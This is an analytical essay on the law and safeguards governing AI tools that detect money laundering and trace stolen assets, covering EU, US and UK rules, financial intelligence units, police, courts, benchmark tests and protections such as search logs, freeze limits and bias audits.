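Federated learning does not limit who chooses the targets. If a government gives every bank a list of opposition donors labelled as criminals, the banks can train a model to find similar people among all their customers without revealing any records to each other. Federated learning also depends on its members following the rules. Commey and colleagues assume that companies may be curious about each other's data but will not sabotage the training. That assumption would fail if a corrupt official controlled one of the banks.

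A system's purpose can also change after people have accepted it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. Banks had sent those messages to move money, and the public learned of the searches only when newspapers reported them in 2006. Law can restrict a new use, but in this case the agreement came nine years after the searches began. Under that 2010 agreement with the EU, the Treasury may search the European data only in terrorism cases, and Europol checks its requests.

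Most partnerships do not yet use these technologies in their operations. The reasons they give include cost, a lack of skills and suppliers, legal uncertainty, and doubts about whether the tools are fast and accurate enough.

### Does catching launderers require a full map of payments?

Supporters of pooling financial data argue that launderers already work across banks and borders, so investigators who see one bank at a time will keep failing to catch them. Kleptocracy cases fit this argument well. Teodorin Nguema Obiang, for example, spent money on four continents. Critics reply that a complete record of payments is dangerous whoever holds it, because it shows who pays a divorce lawyer, an abortion clinic or an opposition party, and the next election may replace a careful custodian with a vindictive one.

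The evidence so far is too weak to justify pooling all payment data. The large gains come from a simulation designed around cross-border schemes, and the British simulation showed only a modest improvement. No published test appears to have used real payments to compare a full pool with sharing based on suspicion, as in COSMIC. Such a test could show how much crime the narrower approach misses. It will miss some, because no single bank has reason to suspect a well-designed scheme.

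National pools linked by federated learning look like a reasonable compromise, since in the Aurora test they found 70 percent of launderers, compared with 75 percent for a single international pool. But the linked pools identified networks only within each country. For an asset tracer, the link between a ministry's account at home and a villa abroad may matter more than another suspicious name. National pools are also least safe in the countries with the worst grand corruption, because the suspects may control them.

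## What does existing law require of these systems?

No large jurisdiction appears to have a single law for software that searches for laundered money. The legal duties depend on who runs the software, so the same model may be subject to strict rules in a police force, lighter ones in a bank and very few in a financial intelligence unit (FIU). Several of the most important European rules do not apply yet.

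### Banks in the European Union

The most specific rule is Article 76 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which the European Union adopted in May 2024 and which applies from 10 July 2027. It lets a bank act on the output of an automated system, including an AI system, on three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the bank obtained through its checks on customers.
- A person intervenes meaningfully in any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone who is not a regular customer, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer.
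- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report (SAR).

Suppose a German bank's model flags a foreign student whose relatives pay the tuition, and the bank reports the student and closes the account. The student can demand an explanation of the closure but not of the report. If suspicion was the only reason for the closure, the bank must explain the closure without revealing the report. Article 76 does not specify how, and a bank that fears tipping off a criminal may give a reason too vague for the student to answer.

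The list of decisions that need human intervention also omits delaying an existing customer's payment, which was the harm that Jayesh Shah alleged against HSBC.

On a strict reading, the condition on data would prevent a model that helps decide whether to close accounts from using another bank's warning. Customer checks fall under Chapter III of the regulation, while the information-sharing partnerships that Article 75 permits fall under Chapter VI. Passing on such warnings is a main purpose of these partnerships, and supervisors may read the condition more loosely.

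Banks may process data on criminal offences and sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, only when strictly necessary. The data must be accurate, current and from reliable sources, and banks must not use them to reach discriminatory decisions. Banks' procedures must also distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. That requirement would be hard to meet with a program that averages hostile press articles into one score.

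Article 77 requires banks to record each assessment of a possible suspicion and keep the record for five years, even if they decide not to report the suspicion. An auditor could use these records to estimate how often a bank's alerts are wrong, but the article does not require anyone to do so.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Banks must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the law allows such decisions, people generally have at least the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the result.

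The EU Court of Justice has limited firms' ability to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by buying a score from another company and having an employee rubber-stamp the result. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

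The same reasoning could apply to companies that sell laundering-risk scores. If a bank closes 97 of every 100 accounts that a supplier scores above 0.9, the supplier is arguably making the decision. That argument is much weaker if the bank's staff investigate each case and keep half the accounts open. The ruling concerned credit, however, and the Court has not yet applied it to laundering risk.

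In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the Court added that a person is entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

### Why the AI Act mostly leaves banks' monitoring alone

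The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their developers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, test accuracy, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. The Act's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists most of the uses that count as high-risk. One is assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud.

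The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, do not extend the exception for financial fraud to money laundering, which they treat as a separate offence. They still leave a system that looks only for laundering off the high-risk list, because it does not assess anyone's credit. A system that does both jobs may be high-risk. Oddly, this means that a model that helps a bank close someone's account over suspected laundering is not high-risk, although one that helps it refuse the same person an overdraft is.

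A recent amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, may help banks test their monitoring for bias. Previously, only developers of high-risk AI systems had this legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends it to users of those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. A bank could therefore use data on ethnicity, where strictly necessary, to measure whether its model wrongly flags one group more often than another, though the amendment does not require such tests.

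### Banks in the United States

American rules rely on supervisors more than on customers' rights. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. Under this guidance, people independent of a model's developers should check that its method is sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. That comparison is difficult for money laundering because banks seldom find out whether suspected laundering was real.

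A 2021 joint statement explained how these principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems and stressed that the guidance did not have the force of law. In April 2026, regulators replaced both documents with more flexible guidance that appears to exclude generative AI and agents, so the newest tools may have the least specific guidance.

Since 2017, a binding New York rule has required state-licensed banks to test their monitoring systems before and after introducing them, and a senior officer or the board to confirm compliance every year. The rule covers the data, the logic of the detection scenarios and the output, whether or not the system uses machine learning.

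Congress sought something similar nationally in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which told the Treasury to set standards for testing compliance technology, including machine learning. The Treasury does not appear to have issued them. FinCEN has instead concentrated on the general rule for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, proposing new versions in 2024 and April 2026. The later proposal would generally reserve enforcement for significant or systemic failures in how a bank runs its programme. This would lower a bank's risk of being penalised for trying a new model, but also for running a mediocre one.

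American law makes it a crime to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report, and it protects banks from civil liability for filing one. A customer whom a model wrongly flags therefore has little prospect of suing over the report. Under guidance from October 2025, banks also need not document a decision *not* to file, a record that Europe's Article 77 requires. An American bank that doesn't keep this record may be unable to show how many of its model's flags its staff rejected.

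### Banks in Britain

The FCA has no separate rulebook for AI. In announcing its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), it confirmed that it does not plan extra regulations and will rely on existing frameworks based on broad principles.

The FCA's Financial Crime Guide describes good controls but does not create binding rules. When the FCA revised the guide in 2024, firms asked for examples of machine learning, according to *FCA*, a note on the changes by the law firm CMS. The regulator replied that it was exploring the technology and whether the guide needed further updates. It now plans to publish examples of good and poor practice in governing AI, FOW (2026) reported in June. Banks can use such examples to learn what a supervisor expects, but a customer cannot enforce them.

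Customers' rights come from data protection law, which Britain relaxed on 5 February 2026. Firms can now make significant decisions by computer alone in more situations, although they still need a stronger justification when they use sensitive data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so they usually won't apply to a bank whose analysts review every flag, even if the reviews are poor.

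A separate rule helps customers more directly. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice before closing a payment account, with a reason specific enough for the customer to understand. There are exceptions for some cases of suspected serious crime and for any case where an explanation would be unlawful, so the student whose account a bank has reported may still receive no reason.

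### Financial intelligence units

Under Recital 59 of the AI Act, financial intelligence units (FIUs) doing administrative work under anti-money-laundering law should not count as law enforcement for the high-risk list. The European Commission repeats this in its draft guidelines. Lawmakers had reason to make the distinction, since most reports an FIU analyses never lead to a prosecution, and an FIU normally passes cases to others instead of charging anyone.

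But an FIU's analysis helps determine whom the police investigate. Suppose an FIU scores 10,000 reported people and sends the top 100 to detectives. If the scoring counts as administrative analysis, the software does not have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, data quality, logs or human oversight. The same software would have to meet them if detectives ran it on the same people to find suspects. A good model can spare the other 9,900 people an investigation, but the 100 selected suffer if the model is bad, and the Act does not require anyone to test the FIU's model to find out.

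The boundary is also unclear where an FIU belongs to a police force. Under the draft guidelines, classification depends on the task rather than the agency's name, but the developer classifies the system first, based on its own statement of what the system is for. A developer could describe a tool that ranks suspects as "analysis of reports", and it would then be up to a regulator to challenge that description.

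Other laws fill part of the gap. Data protection rules still apply to financial intelligence units (FIUs). An EU directive that member states must put into national law by July 2027 also requires each FIU to have a fundamental rights officer, who can examine the FIU's work and give non-binding opinions. With technical help, the officer could find a biased model but might not be able to stop its use.

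Two European judgments suggest courts could demand more. The first, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), concerned an EU directive that requires airlines to send passenger records to national units, which compare them with databases and with criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. The EU Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. A person must review every match individually. The criteria must exist before the search, and the units may not use self-learning AI that can change them without human intervention and review.

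The Court was concerned about errors. In 2018 and 2019, at least five of every six people flagged by the automated checks were found on review to be false matches. Rule-based money-laundering alerts are reportedly wrong even more often.

By analogy, an FIU would have a weak legal position if it searched everyone's payments with a model that rewrites its own criteria during the search. A model that developers train, test and then freeze is harder to assess. It does not change during use, but its developers may still be unable to explain why it selected a particular person, and the Court also worried that this opacity could prevent people from challenging a result. The judgment interprets a law on passenger data, so it does not settle either case for financial records.

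The second judgment concerned SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records, such as those on tax, benefits and housing, to flag people for possible fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and people had no general right to be told that the system had flagged them. The government argued that disclosure would help fraudsters. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found too few safeguards to make up for the secrecy.

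A financial intelligence unit (FIU) has a stronger case for secrecy than a benefits office, but the SyRI judgment implies that if the public cannot see a model used on financial data, someone independent must still be able to check it. The judgment binds only the Dutch state and concerns one law, but its reasoning rests on the European Convention on Human Rights, which also applies in Britain.

In the United States, White House instructions issued in April 2025 require federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and provide human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a serious effect on someone. FinCEN could argue that AI that generates leads for investigators does not meet this definition.

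### Police and prosecutors

European police face the strictest rules. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The Act still allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Police could therefore use software to help investigate a minister who received an unexplained $2 million payment, but not to predict from age, job and family alone who will embezzle money.

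Many permitted police uses are high-risk. They include profiling people while detecting or investigating crime, and judging whether evidence is reliable. The European Commission's draft guidelines draw some fine distinctions that matter for asset tracing:

| Police use | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Searching seized files, linking records or building a timeline | Outside the category for reliability of evidence |
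| Checking whether a bank statement is forged | High-risk |
| Finding suspicious patterns in payments alone | Not high-risk |
| Adding personal data and assessing the people behind the payments | High-risk |

The boundary between the last two is hard to apply because the guidelines list names and account numbers among the personal data that could turn a payment search into profiling, and every tracing program needs account numbers to connect payments. The more useful test in the guidelines is whether the program assesses a person. A graph neural network that scores account holders would meet that test, while a search for circular payments might not.

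The rules on profiling protect natural persons, so company-risk scores may fall outside them, but this becomes doubtful if a score uses the owners' ages or political connections. A developer cannot avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among several LLM agents, because the guidelines treat connected agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system.

Adding a human reviewer also does not change a system's classification under the AI Act, whereas human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. *When is a decision automated*, a study of migration and asylum systems, argues that legal definitions fail to cover the many programs that assist officials instead of replacing them. Most asset-tracing software assists officials in this way, so the AI Act's approach suits it better where the Act applies.

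The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The first standard, on developers' quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Only the December 2027 date matters for most asset tracing.

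Older systems have more time to comply. If a police force starts using a high-risk system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the force and the supplier have until 2 August 2030. A system introduced a month or two later must comply immediately, which gives agencies a reason to buy early.

In February 2023, the German Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police combine and analyse their databases to prevent crime. Hesse used Palantir's software. The court held that such analysis intrudes on people's rights by using data for a new purpose and by producing new knowledge about them. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

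The court held that a more intrusive search needs a stronger justification, but it did not ban the software. A narrow search of records on known suspects needs less justification than an open-ended search that also covers witnesses, victims and bystanders, especially if a self-learning system does the searching. Searching payment records would probably need a stronger justification, because they include many people who did nothing except receive money from a suspect. The ruling binds German lawmakers, and it concerned preventing crimes more than prosecuting past ones.

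American constitutional law protects financial records much less. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records that their bank holds. Congress added some protection two years later, but that protection does not cover suspicious activity reports (SARs).

British police must generally provide safeguards, including notice and a chance to respond, for significant decisions that a computer makes alone. They may withhold those two if providing them would harm an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

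### Courts

Annex III also classes AI as high-risk when a court uses it to research facts or law, or to apply the law to a case. This category covers only judicial authorities and those acting for them. It would include a judge who asked a language model whether a chain of payments proved ownership of a villa, in a criminal trial or a civil confiscation case, but not a lawyer who asked the same model the same question while preparing the case.

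The AI Act therefore regulates the judge's tools more closely than the parties' evidence. The rules of evidence determine whether a court admits a program's output, as in the Bitcoin Fog case.

### What FATF standards add

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no recommendation specifically on machine learning. Under Recommendation 15, countries and firms should assess the laundering risks of new technologies before using them. Recommendation 18 requires firms to have internal controls and an independent audit function, and Recommendation 29 requires financial intelligence units to be operationally independent. In a non-binding 2021 report on new technologies, FATF encouraged firms to use explainable systems and protect privacy.

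Countries that fail FATF's evaluations against these standards can face economic pressure. The standards don't require a country to measure how many innocent customers its banks flag, so a government gains little in an evaluation by reducing that number.

### Who owes what?

Most of these systems can undergo "independent" testing without an outsider. A bank's own audit department can often do it, and developers of most high-risk police and court systems may certify their own compliance with the AI Act. Data protection authorities can inspect many of the organizations that use these systems, but no rule requires the authorities to audit every model.

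| User | Testing of the model | Explanation to the person | Human review | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bank, from July 2027 | No specific accuracy test | Yes, except about SARs | Yes, for listed decisions about customers | Only of sharing partnerships, if supervisors ask |
| US bank | Expected under guidance; mandatory in New York | No general right | No general rule | Independent testing, which may be internal |
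| UK bank | General duty to have effective controls | Often, with exceptions for crime and tipping off | On request after fully automated decisions | Independent audit in larger firms, which may be internal |
| EU FIU | None under the AI Act for administrative analysis | Rarely | Limits on fully automated decisions | No routine audit of models |
| EU police, high-risk uses from December 2027 | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for investigations | Yes | Usually none before use |
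| EU court, high-risk uses from December 2027 | Yes | Through the AI Act and the court's reasons | Yes, the judge must decide | Usually none before use |

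## Which safeguards should more capable systems have?

Existing law bases duties mainly on who runs a system. As LLM agents take over more of an investigation, it also matters how much they may do before a person decides. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime has called for "defined levels of autonomy", with humans accountable for important decisions. Four levels would cover most asset tracing.

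| Level | What the system does | What becomes worse | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching on request | Looks up someone an investigator has named | Searches of opponents; confusion between namesakes | Search logs, purpose limits, links to original records |
| Ranking cases | Chooses whom investigators look at first | Bias across thousands of people; guilty people whom nobody examines | Published error rates, outside audit, a test for political bias |
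| Recommending a freeze or report | Builds the file and proposes what to do | Approval of a persuasive but incomplete file | Checks on each link, judicial approval, defence access |
| Acting without case-by-case approval | Holds payments or files reports itself | One fault harms many people before anyone notices | Short time limits, daily caps, notice, compensation |

Each level also needs the safeguards of the levels above it in the table. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes an agent that searches customer records when an analyst asks. Its instructions are to treat the bank's database as its only source, cite what it finds and point out missing information. The analyst can see which tools the agent used. This helps because a language model may not follow its instructions.

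Banks already hold some payments automatically. Suppose a bank's system checks 10 million payments a day and wrongly holds one in 100,000, or 100 a day. If a faulty update raises the rate to one in 1,000, the system will wrongly hold 10,000 payments the next day. A cap of 500 holds a day would limit the damage, although criminals might send decoy payments to use it up. Automatic action makes sense for short payment holds because money can leave an account in seconds, but a house takes weeks to sell, so a judge has time to look at the evidence.

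### Testing and audit

Before using a system, an agency can test it on solved cases that its developers have not seen and publish the error rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does this for face recognition, testing companies' programs on private photographs and publishing the results, including differences between demographic groups.

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 24 real cryptocurrency cases. The agent started with a few known transfers from each case and had to find the rest of the laundering. Its median precision was 95 percent and its median recall 66 percent, but in three cases its precision was below 20 percent. In one of these, the theft from the exchange Bitpoint, only about 1 percent of the addresses it identified belonged to the case. An agency that froze them all would have frozen mostly unrelated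 accounts. Some of the apparent errors may be laundering that earlier researchers failed to label, and the agent attempted each case only once. Still, an agency that published only the median would hide cases like Bitpoint, where acting on the software's output would be dangerous.

Assembling the test cases takes the most work, and few solved kleptocracy cases are available. Solved cases are also the ones that existing methods could solve, so a good result may not carry over to better-hidden money. A model's training data may also include accounts of famous cases.

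An outside auditor can look for failures that such tests miss. Norway's auditor general began auditing the central government's use of AI in 2023, according to U4. In asset tracing, the auditor should also check a random sample of low-scoring cases, because otherwise nobody learns what the system overlooked. The auditor could also plant documents to see whether a search finds them. Document software at Britain's Serious Fraud Office omitted material because of formatting and encoding problems, which raised doubts about whether searches in past cases had been complete.

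Audits have to cover the staff as well as the model. Brazil's procurement tool Alice helped suspend or cancel tenders worth about $1.75 billion between 2019 and 2022, but it sent auditors more email alerts than they could read. Outside audits require technical staff with access to secret files, and they offer little protection if the auditor answers to a ruler whose friends are under suspicion.

### Who searched for whom, and why

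A search log records the official, the person searched for, the time and the stated reason. To make tampering detectable, the system adds to each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. An official with full control of the log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the agency should send the latest hash to a court or foreign partner every day.

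Estonia lets residents see online which public bodies have looked up their data in state registers. The service covers much of this data, with exceptions for matters such as criminal investigations. The technology is cheap, but someone has to read the logs. An official can also enter a false reason for a search, or ask a friend at a bank to search instead. A dishonest agency could use the exception for investigations to hide improper searches. An outside inspector therefore needs to see every entry, including those still secret from the person concerned.

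Purpose limits restrict which searches the system will run. A pool of bank data might allow only searches tied to an open case number and a listed crime. When the US Treasury searches European SWIFT messages, overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can block a search as it happens. But in 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found that Europol had approved all of the Treasury's requests for data, even though they were too vague to check properly. A purpose limit therefore needs a reviewer who has enough detail to refuse a request. Purpose limits may also force investigators looking for bribes to ignore evidence of another crime, and a government can later add crimes to the list.

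### Freezes, notice and compensation

In a survey by the Egmont Group (2025), 41 of 59 financial intelligence units (FIUs) could suspend payments or freeze assets, most of them only for short periods such as 72 hours or ten days. Latvia's FIU must describe the suspected crime in its order and may freeze no more than the suspected criminal money. The owner receives the order and has 30 days to appeal to a judge. Before suspending a payment, France's FIU asks the court whether it intends to seek a seizure.

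Short time limits on freezes protect innocent owners, but a freeze can expire before a foreign court's papers arrive, and the money may then disappear. The Egmont Group report suggests letting police obtain an urgent freezing order from a judge that lasts up to 90 days. This seems better than letting the FIU freeze money for longer on its own authority.

Judicial approval is a weaker safeguard when the judge hears only one side. In the *Baker* case over three London homes, a High Court judge approved an unexplained wealth order on the National Crime Agency's evidence alone. Mrs Justice Lang discharged it after hearing from the owners, explaining in *NCA v Baker + Ors* that she had "considerably more evidence". A prompt hearing with both sides may therefore protect owners more than the initial approval does.

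Owners can ask for that hearing only if they know about the freeze. Notice can wait until the money is secure, but the order should set a date for it. FATF's *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025) shows why compensation matters too. Officials in an unnamed country seized a traveller's cash after a dog signalled drug residue. He got it back after a year in court, but he had spent twice that amount on legal fees. The court held that he had not technically won, because the government had dropped the case.

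A compensation rule should cover abandoned cases like this one. For small automated freezes, the agency could pay a fixed daily sum without waiting for a claim, since few people would hire a lawyer to recover £300. The strongest objection is that agencies would avoid pursuing rich suspects, whose losses could be very large. A cap on payments would make this less likely, but an honest business could then lose more than it gets back.

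### Letting the defence test the method

An agent may give a different answer each time it runs, so the agency should save the model version, the instructions, every search and every result. A defence expert can then follow or repeat the work. In the AMLBench tests, the system kept the full record even when the agent condensed its working notes.

Outside experts may also need access to the code. In 2016 a US federal judge ordered New York City's forensic laboratory to let a defence expert examine its DNA program. The expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations, possibly without users knowing. Such reviews are slow and expensive, and companies fear losing trade secrets. Still, an agency that cannot prove its case from original records alone should buy only from suppliers that agree to inspection.

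### The minister's sister and the villa

Suppose an LLM agent reports that a minister's sister owns a €4 million villa abroad. A company register lists her as the owner of company A. Leaked files show that A owns B, a filing shows that B owns C, and the land register names C as the owner of the villa. The table shows what investigators should establish before each step.

| Step | What they need | What they must check | Who decides |
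|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A reasoned suspicion about the right person | Her birth date or identity number; the original of each record; the dates of ownership; her own income | An analyst at a bank or FIU |
| Freeze | Reasonable grounds to suspect that crime paid for the villa | Certified records; evidence of where the money came from; the risk of a sale; the effect on residents and lenders | A judge |
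| Confiscation | Proof that meets the court's standard | The crime; the payments from it to the purchase; the sister's explanation; other people's claims on the villa | A court that has heard both sides |

An agent that matches names across registers could easily overlook dates and join correct records into a false chain of ownership. If the sister sold A in 2019 and A bought B in 2020, she never owned the villa, even though every record is correct.

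If the dates do overlap, the chain supports a report, provided it states which links remain uncertain. A freeze needs evidence about where the money came from, because the sister may have a successful business of her own. The least harmful freeze would stop C from selling the villa while the family keeps living there. The Egmont survey found that only 17 of 59 FIUs could freeze property or block its transfer. Latvia's FIU froze about 90 properties between 2020 and 2023.

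The *Baker* case shows how connections between people can mislead investigators about where money came from. The National Crime Agency assumed that the money for one of the three homes came from Rakhat Aliyev, the former husband of Dariga Nazarbayeva, whose father was then Kazakhstan's president. The agency pointed to people who had worked for Aliyev's companies and later helped manage the homes, and noted that another man had worked at the justice ministry while Aliyev was deputy foreign minister. The judge saw no reason to assume that he and Aliyev had dealt with each other. Nazarbayeva's lawyers produced records of a share sale and of payments through Cyprus to the law firm that handled the purchase.

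An agent can find hundreds of connections like these in an afternoon. They are good reasons to look further, but they do not show who paid.

The sister's explanation needs checking just as carefully. Mayne and Heathershaw (2022), in *Criminality Notwithstanding*, blame the agency for not rebutting what Nazarbayeva's lawyers supplied, and ask whether Nazarbayeva had in effect sold some of the shares to herself. If the minister's sister says she paid for the villa by selling shares, investigators should find out who bought them and where the buyer got the money. Even if she cannot explain where her money came from, a court still has to decide whether the law lets it presume the money was criminal.

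### Can a person still review the file?

In the AMLBench case involving the gaming company Vulcan Forged, the agent looked at 1,299 transfers and submitted 712, all of them correct. A reviewer would need almost 24 hours to check the submitted transfers at two minutes each. It is quicker to check a random sample of 60. If the sample contains no errors, the reviewer can be about 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the submitted transfers are wrong.

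But checking a sample of the file cannot reveal what the agent left out. In the theft from the exchange Bybit, 94 percent of the 2,085 transfers that the agent submitted were correct, though they made up only about 1 percent of the laundering. A reviewer who checked a sample of those transfers would have found few errors. In the villa case, the missing page could be the one that records the sale of company A.

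Supporters argue that an agent's file can be easier to check than an investigator's, because every claim can link to its source. Sceptics reply that a reviewer who gets all the facts from the agent has no basis for disagreeing with it. Both arguments are sound, and which applies depends on how the agency organises the review. A reviewer could write down a provisional view before seeing the agent's recommendation. A second investigator, or an agent built on a different model, could search only for innocent explanations.

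The agency can also test whether its reviewers notice mistakes. Airports test their security staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. An asset recovery team could similarly mix practice files containing false links into real work, as long as none could reach a court. If reviewers caught only 20 of 50 planted errors, their approval would be weak protection, and the agency should apply the limits it would set for a system that acts on its own.

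### A test for political bias

In a Czech study that U4 describes, models identified more than 85 percent of politically connected firms from their finances and industry alone. A model can therefore infer political ties even after party membership is deleted from the data, so auditors need to examine its results.

One test compares the success rates of investigations into people from different parties who had similar risk scores. Suppose prosecutors investigate 20 government allies with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and 14 of the cases (70 percent) end in a conviction or confiscation. They also investigate 100 opponents with scores in the same range and succeed in 40 cases (40 percent). The difference suggests that prosecutors accept weaker evidence when deciding to investigate opponents.

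The test can mislead if corruption is more common in one group. Suppose that 10 percent of officials in government steal public money and 2 percent of opposition politicians do, since people in office have more opportunity. Suppose also that a warning sign is ten times as common among thieves as among honest people. Then 53 percent of the officials who show the sign are thieves, compared with 17 percent of the opposition politicians who show it. A model that ignores who holds office gives them all the same score. Prosecutors who treat everyone with that score alike will succeed about three times as often against officials as against opposition politicians. The score still leads to too many investigations of the opposition, even though the prosecutors are impartial.

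Selective labels are a harder problem, because auditors learn the outcome only for people whom prosecutors chose to pursue. U4 raises this concern about a Colombian study that used disciplinary prosecutions to predict misconduct by mayors, since politics can influence who is prosecuted and when. The outcomes may also be false. If a government controls the courts and wins 95 percent of its cases against opponents, that high win rate would make it appear, by this test, to treat them too leniently.

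An independent panel could avoid some of these problems by reviewing a random sample of cases at each score, including people whom nobody investigated. The panel would judge the evidence with names and parties removed, although a well-known politician may still be recognisable. Detecting a gap between 70 and 40 percent requires a sample of about 42 cases in each group, while a gap between 50 and 40 percent requires about 390. Few countries have that many corruption cases, so auditors should examine the files when they find a large gap, but should not take a small one as proof of fairness.

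### Supplying tools to a suspect's government

Tests will not protect a ruler's opponents if the ruler can ignore the results. A company or donor that supplies tracing software to such a government could require outside audits, keep a copy of the search log abroad and reserve the right to switch the system off. The return of stolen money offers a precedent. The United States and Jersey returned more than $308 million linked to the former Nigerian dictator Sani Abacha under an agreement that named the projects to fund and the civil society groups that would help monitor them.

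FATF notes that some governments see such conditions as an attack on their sovereignty. It is also harder to check whether an official has used the software to search for a journalist than whether a government has built a road. Withdrawing the software may only cause a delay, since a government can run capable open-weight models on its own computers. Conditions probably work best when the supplier also controls something harder to replace, such as access to foreign records.

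A second jurisdiction can provide another check. In the Egmont survey, 35 of 59 FIUs could freeze assets at a foreign unit's request. Before freezing assets for a government with a political interest in the case, they could require at least one essential link to come from records that government does not control. This would also slow honest requests, and some countries already answer late or not at all. It also cannot stop a government from freezing an opponent's account at home.

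The same caution should apply to evidence that clears a suspect. In *Baker*, Kazakh prosecutors had found no transfer of illegal assets from Aliyev to Nazarbayeva, and the judge considered this a powerful argument in her favour. Mayne and Heathershaw object that evidence from the Kazakh authorities was probably politically biased, because the family controlled the country.

Donors can also give the tools to people outside the government. Transparency International UK (2020) says it had identified the three London homes in an earlier investigation with the BBC and the reporting group Finance Uncovered. These groups could not freeze assets or compel a bank to answer, which limits both the good and the harm they can do. Journalists can still accuse the wrong person, and police can raid their offices. Tools that search only public records and run on servers abroad would reduce both risks. Courts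 and national auditors that are still independent are also worth supplying.

### Do safeguards help kleptocrats?

Mayne and Heathershaw make a serious case that legal protections favour corrupt officials, who can hire professionals to make their wealth look lawful. They contrast Nazarbayeva with the wife of Jahangir Hajiyev, a jailed Azerbaijani banker, who failed to overturn her unexplained wealth order. Nazarbayeva still had her government's support, which Hajiyev had lost. If the orders work only against people who have fallen from power, they may strengthen those still in it. The National Crime Agency also had to pay £1.5 million for the other side's costs in *Baker*, which gave it a strong reason to avoid similar cases. Enforcement is already weak in most places, and FATF (2025) rates more than 80 percent of jurisdictions as having low or moderate effectiveness in asset recovery.

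The agency lost *Baker* largely because it had assumed where the money came from. Earlier checks might have saved the case or stopped the agency from bringing a bad one. Logging a search takes no time, and confirming a birth date or opening a deed usually takes minutes. Most of the delay comes from foreign requests and repeated litigation. Courts can limit that delay by setting deadlines, refusing to hear the same argument twice and keeping the property frozen in the meantime. They can also control how much frozen money the owner spends on lawyers, since some owners have spent the property's whole value on legal fees.

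It is harder to decide who should pay the legal costs when an agency loses. Britain protects the agency, which leaves a wrongly suspected owner with a large bill. A fair compromise would keep that protection for agencies that had checked each link and told the judge about the weaknesses in their evidence, and make other agencies pay.

In a captured state, weaker safeguards would help the kleptocrat. A ruler who can freeze any account within minutes, without a judge's approval or a record of the search, can use that power against the people investigating the ruler's property.
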